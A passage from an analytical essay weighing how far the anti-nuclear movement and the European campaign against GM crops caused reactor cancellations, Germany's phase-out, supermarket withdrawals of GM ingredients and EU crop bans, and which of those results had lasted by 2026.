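| The same, plus each country's own trend (without income) | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

All the falls are statistically significant, and they are steepest in the democracies. But the democracies also had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, an average of about 20 each, compared with fewer than 4 each for the other countries. Relative to these averages, the falls in the second and third rows mean that growth slowed by 5 or 6 per cent of the existing fleet in democracies and by about 8 per cent elsewhere. The proportional fall is larger in democracies only in the first row.

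A bigger problem is that Makarin and colleagues count reactors when they start operating, so a sudden drop in 1986 mostly reflects decisions made in the 1970s. They also estimate that Chernobyl prevented 389 reactors by multiplying the average fall, 0.301 reactors per country per year, by 34 countries and 38 years. This assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace for almost four decades, although US utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident.

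Their evidence on politics within two democracies is more useful. For the United States, they matched campaign donations from fossil fuel companies with votes on nuclear bills in Congress from 1979 to 2014, and tested whether the same member voted differently after receiving more fossil fuel money. Before Chernobyl, members were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power after receiving more. After Chernobyl, they were more likely to do so, particularly on close votes.

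The share of fossil fuel companies that donated also rose by about 4 percentage points relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle, though those that donated did not give significantly more until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. However, the price of oil collapsed in 1986, which gave oil companies other reasons to seek support in Congress. The companies may also have donated to members who were turning against nuclear power for other reasons.

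In the months after the accident, newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising in the six months before it increased their anti-nuclear coverage more than other newspapers did. Makarin and colleagues found no rise in the advertising, so any influence probably came from editors wanting to protect a regular source of income.

The British evidence comes from speeches by members of parliament (MPs) sponsored by mining unions. Miners had an interest in the issue because the Conservative government saw nuclear energy as a way to depend less on them and had defeated their strike of 1984–85. Between 1983 and 1989, the average MP made an anti-nuclear speech about once every four years. After Chernobyl, the yearly number of anti-nuclear speeches per MP rose by about one and a half more among the miners' MPs than among other MPs. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and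 the miners' MPs did not start talking more about health in general.

It is less clear that Chernobyl was the reason. Only 10 per cent of the anti-nuclear speeches mentioned the accident, while 43 per cent mentioned coal. The gap between the miners' MPs and the others opened in 1987, before a general election and while pits were closing rapidly, so the miners' MPs might have attacked nuclear power even without the accident. Speeches were also a weak tool, since parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters.

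### When a rival industry wants the same thing

Despite these doubts, the study identifies coal producers as an ally that histories of protest can easily leave out. They had lobbied against American nuclear programmes since the 1960s, well before the mass demonstrations. Makarin and colleagues also repeat a claim, from a book on oil politics, that the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to the anti-nuclear group Friends of the Earth in 1970. A movement may therefore win partly because a rival industry wants the same result and has money, lobbyists and friendly legislators. The movement can also help the industry, because politicians can defend a vote for safety more easily than a vote for coal.

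*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the study, found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, as we would expect if the fossil fuel industry mattered. But Denmark dropped its nuclear plans while relying heavily on imported energy, so a country could turn away from nuclear power without a large fossil fuel industry of its own.

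Neither version measures how strong the anti-nuclear movement was in each country or district, so neither shows whether lobbyists would have done as well if protesters had not already made reactors controversial.

### Did protest raise costs, or did costs help protest?

Benson tested whether local politics affected the cost of building American power stations. He compared 111 nuclear reactors with 116 coal units, mostly begun in the 1960s and 1970s, using "overnight cost", the cost of construction without interest. He measured politics mainly with an index of how liberal a state's policies were. Reactors cost about 21 per cent more and took about 8 per cent longer to build in a state one standard deviation more liberal than another. For coal units, the difference in cost was about 3 per cent and not statistically significant.

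This pattern fits the movement's history, since many environmentalists of the time preferred coal to nuclear power. If liberal states were simply expensive places to build, coal plants should have cost more there too. But the coal estimate's margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the nuclear one, and a rough calculation suggests the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant. The coal plants Benson studied were also all finished before 1978, while many of the reactors were still under construction in the years of high interest rates that followed.

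Benson had no direct measure of opposition to individual plants. His closest proxy was the number of registered environmental groups in each state, which had no significant relation to nuclear costs. His results are therefore better evidence that a state's political climate mattered than that organised protest did.

The link between protest and cost is more direct in individual cases. In 1971 a citizens' group opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a lawsuit against the Atomic Energy Commission. A federal appeals court ordered the commission to revise its licensing procedures to comply with a new environmental law, and the resulting backlog delayed reactors across the country. At Diablo Canyon in California, opponents demonstrated throughout construction and argued that an earthquake could damage the plant. State agencies gave them many chances to intervene, and the plant opened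 about ten years late.

California banned new reactors in 1978. Benson notes that the ban probably prevented few of them, because orders were ending across the country anyway. But one utility lobbied for an exemption, so at least one company still wanted to build.

Koomey and Hultman argue that some utilities deliberately slowed construction because they no longer needed the electricity, so a long construction time is not in itself evidence that protest was effective. A utility with surplus capacity also has less reason to fight its opponents in court. Reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, although none of them had an accident like Three Mile Island and France's anti-nuclear movement stopped very little.

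Protest also raised costs by causing delays, and high interest rates made those delays more expensive. A five-year delay adds about half to the debt on an idle plant at 8 per cent interest, but doubles it at 15 per cent. Because interest rates had risen, the same lawsuit did far more financial damage in 1980 than it would have in 1970. A 1978 law also began to open the American electricity market to competition. Peter Bradford, a former nuclear regulator, argues that competition ended nuclear construction by making investors, instead of utilities' customers, carry the risk of cost overruns. If he is right, the law also made investors more sensitive to delays caused by protest.

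High costs can stop a reactor without much pressure from a movement. In 2017 two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors after long delays and cost overruns. The estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and work continued only after the federal government promised financial support. Protest in the 1970s may have contributed to the strict rules these projects faced, but nobody has measured how much.

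In the United States, slow growth in electricity demand would most likely have ended most of the reactor orders anyway. Protest probably raised costs and made reactors a more obvious choice for cancellation than coal plants. The movement alone therefore probably prevented well under Kolb's figure of 40 per cent of the programme.

### The German phase-out

The West German anti-nuclear movement had slowed new construction before 1986, but the Greens turned opposition into a plan to close working reactors. The party, which grew partly out of the movement, entered the federal parliament in 1983 and formed a government with the Social Democrats in 1998. In 2000 that government reached an agreement with the utilities, which became law in 2002. The agreement banned new nuclear power stations and limited each existing reactor to a fixed further amount of electricity, based on a working life of about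 32 years. In return, the government promised not to disrupt the reactors' operation in the meantime. On this schedule the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

In 2010 a new coalition under the conservative chancellor Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of twelve years, which moved the last closures to the mid-2030s. Large demonstrations followed. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. Later that month the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a state Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years, to go on to lead a state government for the first time. That summer parliament voted to keep eight reactors closed and shut the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

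The main effect of the Fukushima accident in Germany was to restore a closure timetable that the Greens and Social Democrats had already negotiated. Under that timetable, set in a 2002 law, the last reactors would have closed at about the same time as they did, although several of the eight shut in 2011 would have had some years left. Under the 2010 law, the last reactors would have run more than ten years longer.

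France and Britain kept their reactors after Fukushima, so the accident alone does not explain Germany's phase-out. The anti-nuclear movement alone had not been enough either, since it failed to stop the extension of reactor lifetimes in 2010. After Fukushima, Merkel faced an election against opponents who had a long-standing position on nuclear power and an earlier phase-out law they could propose restoring. The Greens were in opposition, so they influenced the decision mainly through the threat of taking votes from the government.

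After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut gas deliveries to Germany, a German government that again included the Greens postponed the final reactor closures by only three and a half months. The last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), as summarised by Makarin and colleagues, estimate that closing about half of Germany's nuclear plants after Fukushima cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, because power stations burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. That figure does not include the benefit of a lower risk of accidents.

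Suppose a severe accident would cost Germany 500 billion euros. Closing eight reactors would then be worth 3 to 8 billion euros a year only if they would otherwise have had such an accident once every 60 to 170 years. That is an annual risk of between one in 1,300 and one in 500 for each reactor. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate of one in 20,000 for older American reactors. At that rate, an accident would have to cost 15 to 40 times as much for the closures to be worth the same amount. This supports Jarvis and his colleagues' view that policymakers overestimated the danger, though such risk estimates are uncertain.

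The cost estimate also covers only the 2011 closures, not the later ones, which took place when Germany had much more wind and solar power. It doesn't show whether the phase-out encouraged governments to support those alternatives. If it did, the phase-out added pollution in the early years but helped make electricity cleaner later.

### Which results had lasted by 2026

Several governments have reconsidered nuclear power since 2022, first because of the war in Ukraine and then the war in the Middle East. *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". The table compares what opponents had won in eight places with the latest position in each.

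| Country | Earlier result | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | The Zwentendorf reactor never ran | Ban still in force in 2026 |
| Denmark | Parliament excluded nuclear power from energy plans in 1985 | No reactors; the government began to study small ones in 2025 |
| Germany | Last reactors closed in 2023 | Closures stand |
| Italy | Voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and 2011 | Ban still in force in April 2026, with a return under debate |
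| Switzerland | Voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017 | Older reactors still run; the government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |
| Sweden | Parliament decided on a phase-out after a 1980 referendum | Phase-out abandoned; new reactors planned |
| Belgium | A 2003 law required all reactors to close | Law repealed in 2025 and reactors' lives extended |
| Taiwan | Last reactor closed in May 2025 | First steps towards a reversal |

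These policy changes have so far restored little nuclear capacity. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, yet three of its reactors closed that year, and World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) attributes those closures to political decisions. In Taiwan, most voters in an August 2025 referendum supported restarting a plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. By 2026 Taiwan had nevertheless begun what may be a reversal, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

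Repealing a ban only gives companies permission to build, and they still have to find the money. Chinese or Russian companies were responsible for 51 of the 52 reactors whose construction began between 2020 and 2025, according to the industry's annual status report, cited by the anti-nuclear campaigner Green (2026) in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. If Sweden builds new reactors, its earlier decision will look more like a delay, but if investors stay away, much of the reduction will last even though the policy has ended.

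Physical changes are harder to undo than laws. Germany's conservative chancellor, Friedrich Merz, regrets the phase-out but calls it "irreversible" because the plants' operators have told him that demolition has gone too far. A country that delays building can also go without nuclear power for a reactor's entire working life. Reactors that closed between 2021 and 2025 were on average 44 years old, so if Denmark had opened a plant in the early 1980s, it would now be near the end of an average working life. A reactor built there today could not make up for the electricity that plant would have produced.

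Results are less durable when they depend on a temporary alliance. Huge numbers of Ukrainians protested against nuclear power in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, but according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, much of the protest was opposition to Soviet rule. After independence, Ukraine badly needed energy, the movement shrank, and reactors came to supply about half of the country's electricity.

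Most new reactors are now being built in China, which had 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction in September 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. World nuclear output reached a record in 2025, but outside China it was 14 per cent lower than in 2006. Over about twenty years, China has gained some 50 reactors while the rest of the world has lost about as many, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*.

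China builds reactors to meet its own demand and would have wanted them whether or not Germany closed its plants, so this is probably not relocation. The skills and factories needed to build reactors have shifted east, however, partly because Western utilities stopped ordering them. Recent Chinese reactors have taken only four to six years to build, at about $2 billion each, and opponents there have few of the courts, elections and local vetoes that American and German campaigners used. Even so, nuclear power supplies only about 5 per cent of China's electricity, a share that has fallen since 2021 as other sources have grown faster.

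## Tracing the European campaign against genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have inserted in a laboratory. The first to sell widely, in the mid-1990s, either survived a weedkiller that farmers sprayed over the whole field or made a protein that poisoned insect pests. Governments had to approve each crop, farmers had to plant it and food companies had to buy it. This gave opponents more people to pressure than in the case of nuclear power, where a few ministers and utility managers could decide how many reactors a country built.

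Genetically modified (GM) crops began to reach Europe in 1996. By 2000, most large food retailers in northern Europe had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new GM crops.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | The British government links a human brain disease to infected beef |
| Autumn 1996 | Mixed cargoes of GM and ordinary soya arrive from North America |
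| Early 1997 | Austria and Luxembourg ban a GM maize that the EU has approved |
| March 1998 | The British chain Iceland drops GM ingredients |
| February 1999 | GM food leads the British news for over a week |
| March–April 1999 | Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Unilever and Tesco follow Iceland |
| June 1999 | Five governments declare that they will block new approvals |
| May 2004 | The EU approves a GM sweetcorn, which ends the halt |

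### How to test a chain of causes

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera describes two process-tracing tests of whether one event caused another. An explanation that fails a hoop test is wrong. For example, if a supermarket dropped GM ingredients in April, a raid on a maize field that July can't be the reason. Passing the test proves little, since many things happened before April. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation, such as minutes in which directors blamed the protests. Failing to find such minutes would mean little, because companies seldom publish them.

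The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the link is real:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the link is real) / P(evidence if it is not)

Suppose we think there is an even chance that customers' complaints made a supermarket act, and its managers then announce that complaints were the reason. They would almost certainly announce this if it were true, but they might also do so half the time if they had another reason, because it makes them look attentive. The announcement therefore raises the odds that complaints were the reason only from 1:1 to about 2:1.

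Each uncertain link also makes the whole chain less certain. If four links each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being real, the chance that all four are real is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

### Mad cow disease and the newspapers

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. British ministers had spent years assuring people that beef was safe, but in March 1996 the health minister announced that infected beef had probably given people a new form of a human brain disease. Until then GM food had met little hostility in Britain. Two supermarket chains had introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–96, and shoppers received it fairly well, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament (Durant and Lindsey, 2000).

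Durant and Lindsey conclude that BSE helped to set off the later controversy. In January 1999, 25 per cent of newspaper articles about GM food also mentioned BSE or a related term. But this shows only that some journalists connected BSE with GM food. From January to June, the share was 13 per cent, the same as for organic food and farming.

The timing also suggests that BSE alone did not turn people against GM food. Interviewers for Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, asked people about GM food in late 1996, more than six months after the announcement about beef. Between then and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. If BSE had been the only cause, much of the change should already have appeared in the first survey, and Britain, where the epidemic was worst, should not have been the least hostile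 of the three. Nor did BSE create the movement, since *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces its origins to the United States some thirty years earlier.

BSE probably made official reassurance less convincing. In early February 1999, a poll found that most British people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety.

The arrival of GM soya gave campaigners a specific product to object to. Soya is in many everyday foods, and American exporters shipped GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so European food companies could not easily avoid the GM beans or label them accurately.

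For eight to ten days in February 1999, GM food was the lead story in Britain's national press and broadcast news. The coverage was triggered by a letter from about twenty scientists supporting Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had claimed on television, before other scientists had reviewed his results, that GM potatoes damaged rats' immune systems. Campaign groups seem to have done little to start the coverage directly. The *Daily Mail* and the *Independent on Sunday* had already begun their own campaigns for a moratorium, and the leader of the opposition was demanding one in parliament. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's residence only after the story had reached the front pages.

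This link is the hardest to credit to the movement. Environmental and consumer groups had criticised GM food since the first shipments, and journalists could draw on their arguments, but newspapers also had their own reasons to pursue a story that embarrassed the government.

### Why the supermarkets gave way

Iceland, a frozen food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-label products by May. Its founder says this was his personal decision in Walker (2019), *GM food was "foisted on consumers"*. He recalls meeting Peter Melchett, then the director of Greenpeace in Britain, through the press conference that launched the policy. If so, the first withdrawal did not result from negotiations with Greenpeace, although Walker had joined the organisation years before. But he has an obvious interest in stressing his own role. He writes that the policy increased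 sales and that other retailers were indifferent until they saw how customers responded.

The evidence is better for Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, because it resisted for longer. Early in 1999, The Independent reported that nine of the ten biggest chains were looking into replacing GM ingredients but that Tesco had no plans to do so. Tesco reversed its policy at the end of April. According to Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999), the company's explanation was a customer survey in which one in four shoppers wanted GM products removed. Unilever, the manufacturer that owned Birds Eye frozen food, banned GM ingredients in the same week.

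A company's public explanation is weak evidence, but other details support this one. Houchin (1999) reports in *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce* that customers jammed retailers' telephone lines after the February headlines, and many chains set up special hotlines. The retailers were not following the government, since a cabinet minister was still complaining of "media hysteria" in the week Tesco gave way. They were not saving money either, because they had to search for new supplies and mostly charged no more for the replacements.

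Labelling law is a more serious rival explanation. EU rules on labelling GM ingredients took effect in September 1998, and companies may have dropped those ingredients to avoid an unpopular label. *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002) finds that labels did deter companies from using GM ingredients. In the Netherlands, the largest retailers asked suppliers to label any GM ingredient in own-brand products, and most suppliers changed their recipes instead. The law also made it easier for shoppers to refuse GM food. But it doesn't explain why some companies, including retailers, went beyond its requirements by labelling or excluding oils and additives in which no test could detect modified material.

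Three features of the business made it cheap to give way and risky to hold out:

- A visible brand. A supermarket puts its own name on thousands of products, so shoppers who distrust its biscuits may also begin to distrust its soup. Levidow and Bijman argue that the growth of own-label products made retailers more responsive to public concern.
- Little benefit to the shopper. The crops made weeds or insects easier for farmers to control, but the food tasted the same and cost about the same. Tesco's trading law director said customers saw "no new benefits".
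- Easy substitutes. Only about 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize, or fewer than one in a hundred. Farmers elsewhere, especially in Brazil, still grew large amounts of ordinary soya.

In the earlier biscuit example, a shop lost money if more than one customer in eleven stopped buying the biscuits. Far fewer than one in four shoppers may have been willing to act on what they told Tesco's survey, but shops had so little to gain from GM ingredients that losing even a small share of customers would have outweighed the gain.

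Lack of benefit also helps explain why people objected to GM food but not to every use of genetic engineering. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2000) found in *Biotechnology and the European public* that attitudes to medical uses remained positive while opposition to GM food grew. If people had feared the technology itself, we would expect them to have turned against medical uses too.

Retailers then made the change easier for one another. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and chains in France, Belgium, Italy, Switzerland and Ireland formed a consortium to find non-GM supplies. Levidow and Bijman think the retailers cooperated partly to avoid competing over whose food was most strictly GM-free. Sainsbury's checked more than 12,000 products with over 1,000 suppliers and finished in July, four months after its announcement (Farmers Weekly, *Sainsburys eliminates GM food*, 1999). French retailers also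 extended the policy to the Spanish chains they owned, and German retailers told French farmers that they would not buy GM maize.

Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, calls the industry's structure a primary reason for the European movement's success. The seed companies seem not to have considered that structure. When they planned to sell the crops, they concentrated on American farmers, regulators and Wall Street investors more than on shoppers and supermarkets, according to Messer's review of *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro's book on the conflict. Schurman and Munro conclude that the companies might have met less resistance if they had been more willing to listen and change their products.

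### How the EU stopped approving crops

Austria and Luxembourg banned an insect-resistant maize in early 1997, a year before the supermarket chain Iceland acted, and that April more than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering. Public hostility seems to have affected companies and governments separately, although the British withdrawals in spring 1999 probably encouraged ministers elsewhere.

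Opponents could block approvals by winning over governments with 26 votes between them. The fifteen members of the EU had 87 votes, weighted roughly by population, and approval needed 62. In June 1999 Denmark (3 votes), France (10), Greece (5), Italy (10) and Luxembourg (2) declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them from farm to shop. Together they had 30 votes.

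The governments' votes alone could not have kept the halt going, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve a crop when governments failed to agree. It had done this for the maize that Austria banned, over the objections of most member governments. From late 1998 the Commission stopped pushing approvals through. After the bans of 1997, officials had good reason to expect that governments would defy another unpopular approval.

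Campaigners had allies inside several governments. Green parties were in office in France, Germany and Italy by June 1999, and the French environment minister was a Green. As with nuclear power, this makes it hard to separate the movement's effect from the effect of elite conflict, because the Green parties had partly grown out of the same environmental movements.

The five governments may also have wanted to protect European farmers. American maize exports to Europe collapsed because a cargo might contain varieties that the EU had not approved, and this helped maize growers in France. But the EU continued to import approved GM soya for animal feed, and later events fit the governments' stated conditions better than they fit protectionism. In 2003 the EU adopted the rules on labelling and traceability that the five governments had asked for, and in May 2004 it approved a GM sweetcorn. This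 is good evidence that the five wanted those rules, though many governments continued to vote against GM crops and left the Commission to approve them.

### What destroying crops achieved

Activists also pulled up GM plants in fields and test plots. In January 1998 members of the Confédération Paysanne, a union of small farmers, destroyed a stock of GM maize seed in Nérac, in south-western France. In July 1999 Melchett and other Greenpeace activists cut down part of a trial crop of maize in Norfolk, in eastern England. A jury later acquitted them of criminal damage.

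The Norfolk raid fails the hoop test as a cause of the British withdrawals, because Tesco and its main rivals had already announced theirs. The raid could still have affected planting. Durant and Lindsey write that experimental planting in Britain had become "highly problematic", partly because of the threat of vandalism. The British government still completed a large programme of farm trials in 2003.

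Later events suggest that other obstacles mattered more. In March 2004 the government agreed to let farmers grow one weedkiller-tolerant maize under certain conditions. Within weeks the developer, Bayer, gave up on the crop, saying that the conditions and further delays made it uneconomic. By then supermarkets had little interest in it. GMWatch's *UK supermarkets to stay GM-free* (2004), a report republished by a campaign group, found that no British supermarket used GM ingredients in its own-label products, as had been the case in 1999.

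### Why the same crops spread in the United States

In about 2000, American farmers were growing GM varieties on over half of their soya land, a quarter of their maize land and more than 70 per cent of their cotton land, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. The American movement against GM crops was older than the British one and used similar arguments. Yet Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, judge that the American movement had a negligible impact in the late 1990s, while the British one effectively closed the market for GM food. They attribute the difference mainly to the commodity chains, the series of companies that take a crop from farm to shopper, and to the culture of those companies.

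Several differences may help explain why the campaign had less effect in the United States than in Britain. American shops did not have to label GM ingredients, so shoppers could not easily avoid them. Own-label products had a smaller share of American grocery sales, which left supermarkets less exposed to the campaign. American farmers were already planting GM crops widely by 1999, so food companies would have had to separate much of the country's own harvest, whereas British retailers could buy soya elsewhere. The United States also had no BSE crisis at the time. With only two countries to compare, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

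Buyers could stop a GM crop in the United States too. Monsanto, the largest developer of GM seeds, withdrew its insect-resistant potato from sale in 2001 after fast-food chains and makers of crisps and chips told their suppliers they did not want it. In 2004 it shelved a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup. Messer reports that food processors, retailers, restaurants and eventually farmers feared losing customers at home, in Europe and in developing countries.

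Wheat was more vulnerable than soya because people eat it directly, as bread and pasta, while most soya becomes animal feed or oil. American farmers also export about half their wheat. Suppose an acre yields 40 bushels and genetically modified wheat saves its grower $10 an acre in weed control. If foreign buyers refuse American wheat and the price falls by more than 25 cents a bushel, the grower loses more than he saves. His neighbours lose money too, even if they plant ordinary wheat, because buyers can't be sure the two have stayed separate. Even farmers who wanted better weed control therefore had reason to oppose the modified wheat.

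Monsanto had other reasons to give up on both products. The potato had never covered more than a few per cent of American potato land, and farmers could buy a new insecticide that controlled the same pest. The area planted with spring wheat, the main market for the new variety, had been shrinking. Buyers' refusals are well documented, but a more profitable product might have survived them.

In both American cases, European opposition affected farmers outside the EU's jurisdiction, but it had little effect on crops that were already widespread. Farmers worldwide increased their GM planting from about 4 million acres in 1996 to over 100 million in 2000, while European buyers were turning away.

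### The WTO ruling and the national bans

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay", which broke trade rules. It also found that six countries had banned approved crops without properly assessing the risks. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe.

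The complainants won the case, but farmers in Europe planted hardly any more GM crops as a result. The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004, mostly of crops for import. In 2008, France banned the one GM maize its farmers were growing, and Germany banned it in 2009.

In 2015 the EU allowed member governments to prohibit a GM crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, no longer having to produce new evidence of danger. This right was permanent, unlike the temporary halt of 1999. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, used it to keep GM crops out of their fields.

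Only one GM crop is still grown commercially in the EU, an insect-resistant maize that the Commission approved in 1998. Farmers in Spain and Portugal grew about 120,000 hectares of it in 2018, about 0.06 per cent of the roughly 190 million hectares of GM crops grown worldwide.

That share overstates what the movement prevented, because European farmers grow little of the soya and cotton that account for much of the world total. Spain gives a rough idea of how much GM maize the EU might have grown without the campaign. At the peak, in about 2013, Spanish farmers planted the GM variety on nearly a third of their maize land. The same share of the EU's roughly 9 million hectares of grain maize would have been about 3 million hectares. This is probably too high for maize, since the insect that the variety resists does more damage in Spain than in the north, but it leaves out other crops, such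 as weedkiller-tolerant rapeseed and sugar beet. The lasting reduction is probably at least a million hectares, and perhaps several million.

### Animal feed and relocation

European supermarkets never excluded GM crops from animal feed to the same extent. Farmers need far more soya and maize for feed than food companies need for ingredients, so separate non-GM supplies were harder to arrange. Shops also did not have to label meat or milk from animals that had eaten GM feed. Walker calls GM feed the only compromise that Iceland and most other retailers made, because keeping non-GM feed separate had become too expensive.

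For a few years campaigners made some progress. In 2001 the British chains Tesco and Asda were phasing out several kinds of meat and eggs from animals raised on GM feed. American soya exports to Europe had fallen from 9.8 million tonnes in 1995 to 6.8 million in 1999, according to GMWatch's *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products*. But Brazil's currency lost much of its value in early 1999, which made Brazilian soya cheaper regardless of European opinion on GM crops. Brazilian farmers later adopted GM soya too, and in 2013 Tesco and several rivals stopped requiring non-GM feed for their poultry.

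By 2015 EU livestock farmers needed the equivalent of about 36 million tonnes of soya beans a year, but EU farmers grew less than 2 million. Most of the imported soya came from countries where nearly all the crop was GM. Europeans therefore still depend heavily on GM crops, even though their governments keep those crops out of European fields.

Only part of this cultivation was relocated from Europe. Europe bought most of its soya abroad before anyone had modified it, so Argentine and Brazilian farmers would probably have grown these beans for Europe even without the campaign. Only crops that European farmers would have grown and that Europe now imports, such as some of its maize and rapeseed, count as relocated. Where European farmers grew ordinary maize instead of modified maize, production stayed in Europe.

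Research did move, however. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that many European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. German drug companies had responded similarly to an earlier movement. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) found that protest weakened supporters of biotechnology inside the companies, divided their managers and made investment look less certain. Some companies then shifted investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

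### Africa, Asia and Golden Rice

In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize that the United States had sent as food aid during a severe food shortage. The government cited health concerns, and officials also worried that farmers would plant the grain and lose customers in Europe. Messer describes European trade as one way the movement influenced developing countries. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg goes further and blames European governments and campaigners for keeping useful crops from African farmers.

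European influence was not always decisive. South Africa exported food to Europe but still grew GM maize from the late 1990s. Many African countries had no laws for approving GM crops and few companies to sell the seed, and seed companies had designed the early crops for large farms in the Americas. Burkina Faso adopted GM cotton in 2008 but abandoned it in 2016 because the fibres were too short, not because of protest.

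Asian governments have often accepted GM cotton while refusing GM food crops. Indian farmers grow GM varieties on more than 90 per cent of their cotton land, but campaigners kept out an insect-resistant aubergine, which the environment minister halted in 2010 after noisy public hearings. Neighbouring Bangladesh approved the same kind of aubergine in 2013, and its farmers have grown it since 2014.

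The dispute over Golden Rice is about how many people suffered or died because of opposition to the crop. Scientists gave this rice extra genes so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers announced the first version in 2000, but the Philippines did not allow commercial planting until 2021. Greenpeace, the farmers' group MASIPAG and others then went to court, and in April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits until the government could prove that the rice was safe.

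The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because Golden Rice was delayed. Their estimate depends on Golden Rice having been ready for farmers in the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, reply that it wasn't. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders later found that a promising line yielded less than ordinary rice, so they had to start again with another line. Activists destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but it was one of several, and the poor yields delayed the project more.

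Strict regulation is harder to assess. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors of Golden Rice, blames it for most of the lost time, and campaigners helped to bring it about. But governments would have required some safety tests even without a movement. The case against the movement is strongest for the years since 2021, when the crop was finished and had a permit but was then stopped by a lawsuit. How many people the delay has harmed depends on what else they eat. In the Philippines, the share of young children short of vitamin A fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008 without Golden Rice, though it later rose.

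### Gene-edited plants and the rules of 2026

Plant breeders can now change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants altered this way came under the existing law on GM organisms. This extended the campaign's results to a technology that hardly existed in 1999.

The EU has since reversed much of that extension. On 17 June 2026 it adopted separate rules for plants from "new genomic techniques", which cover gene editing and the transfer of genes between plants that could interbreed. According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old law continues to cover these plants. The Commission still has to decide how developers will prove that a plant qualifies.

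The regulation divides them into two categories, as the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains:

- Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They escape most of the law on GM organisms. Seed bags must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not.
- Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval, labels and traceability, and governments can still ban farmers from growing them.

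Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. The campaign of the 1990s fought these two traits. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists these exclusions among the reform's remaining limits, and adds that the EU has no comparable rules for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

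The new regulation therefore leaves the campaign's original result in place, since older GM crops remain under the old law, with their labels and national bans. Even GMWatch, which opposes the reform, accepts in *Review 606* that the industry has not rolled back the restrictions on these crops.

Shoppers can't refuse a category 1 ingredient if the packet doesn't mention it, which weakens the method that worked in 1999. Retailers could still demand written guarantees from their suppliers, as they did for oils in which nobody could detect modified material. Seed labels and a public database of varieties would help them, but they would have to pay for the checks themselves. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food producers, warns of large obstacles for companies that want to keep such plants out of their products.

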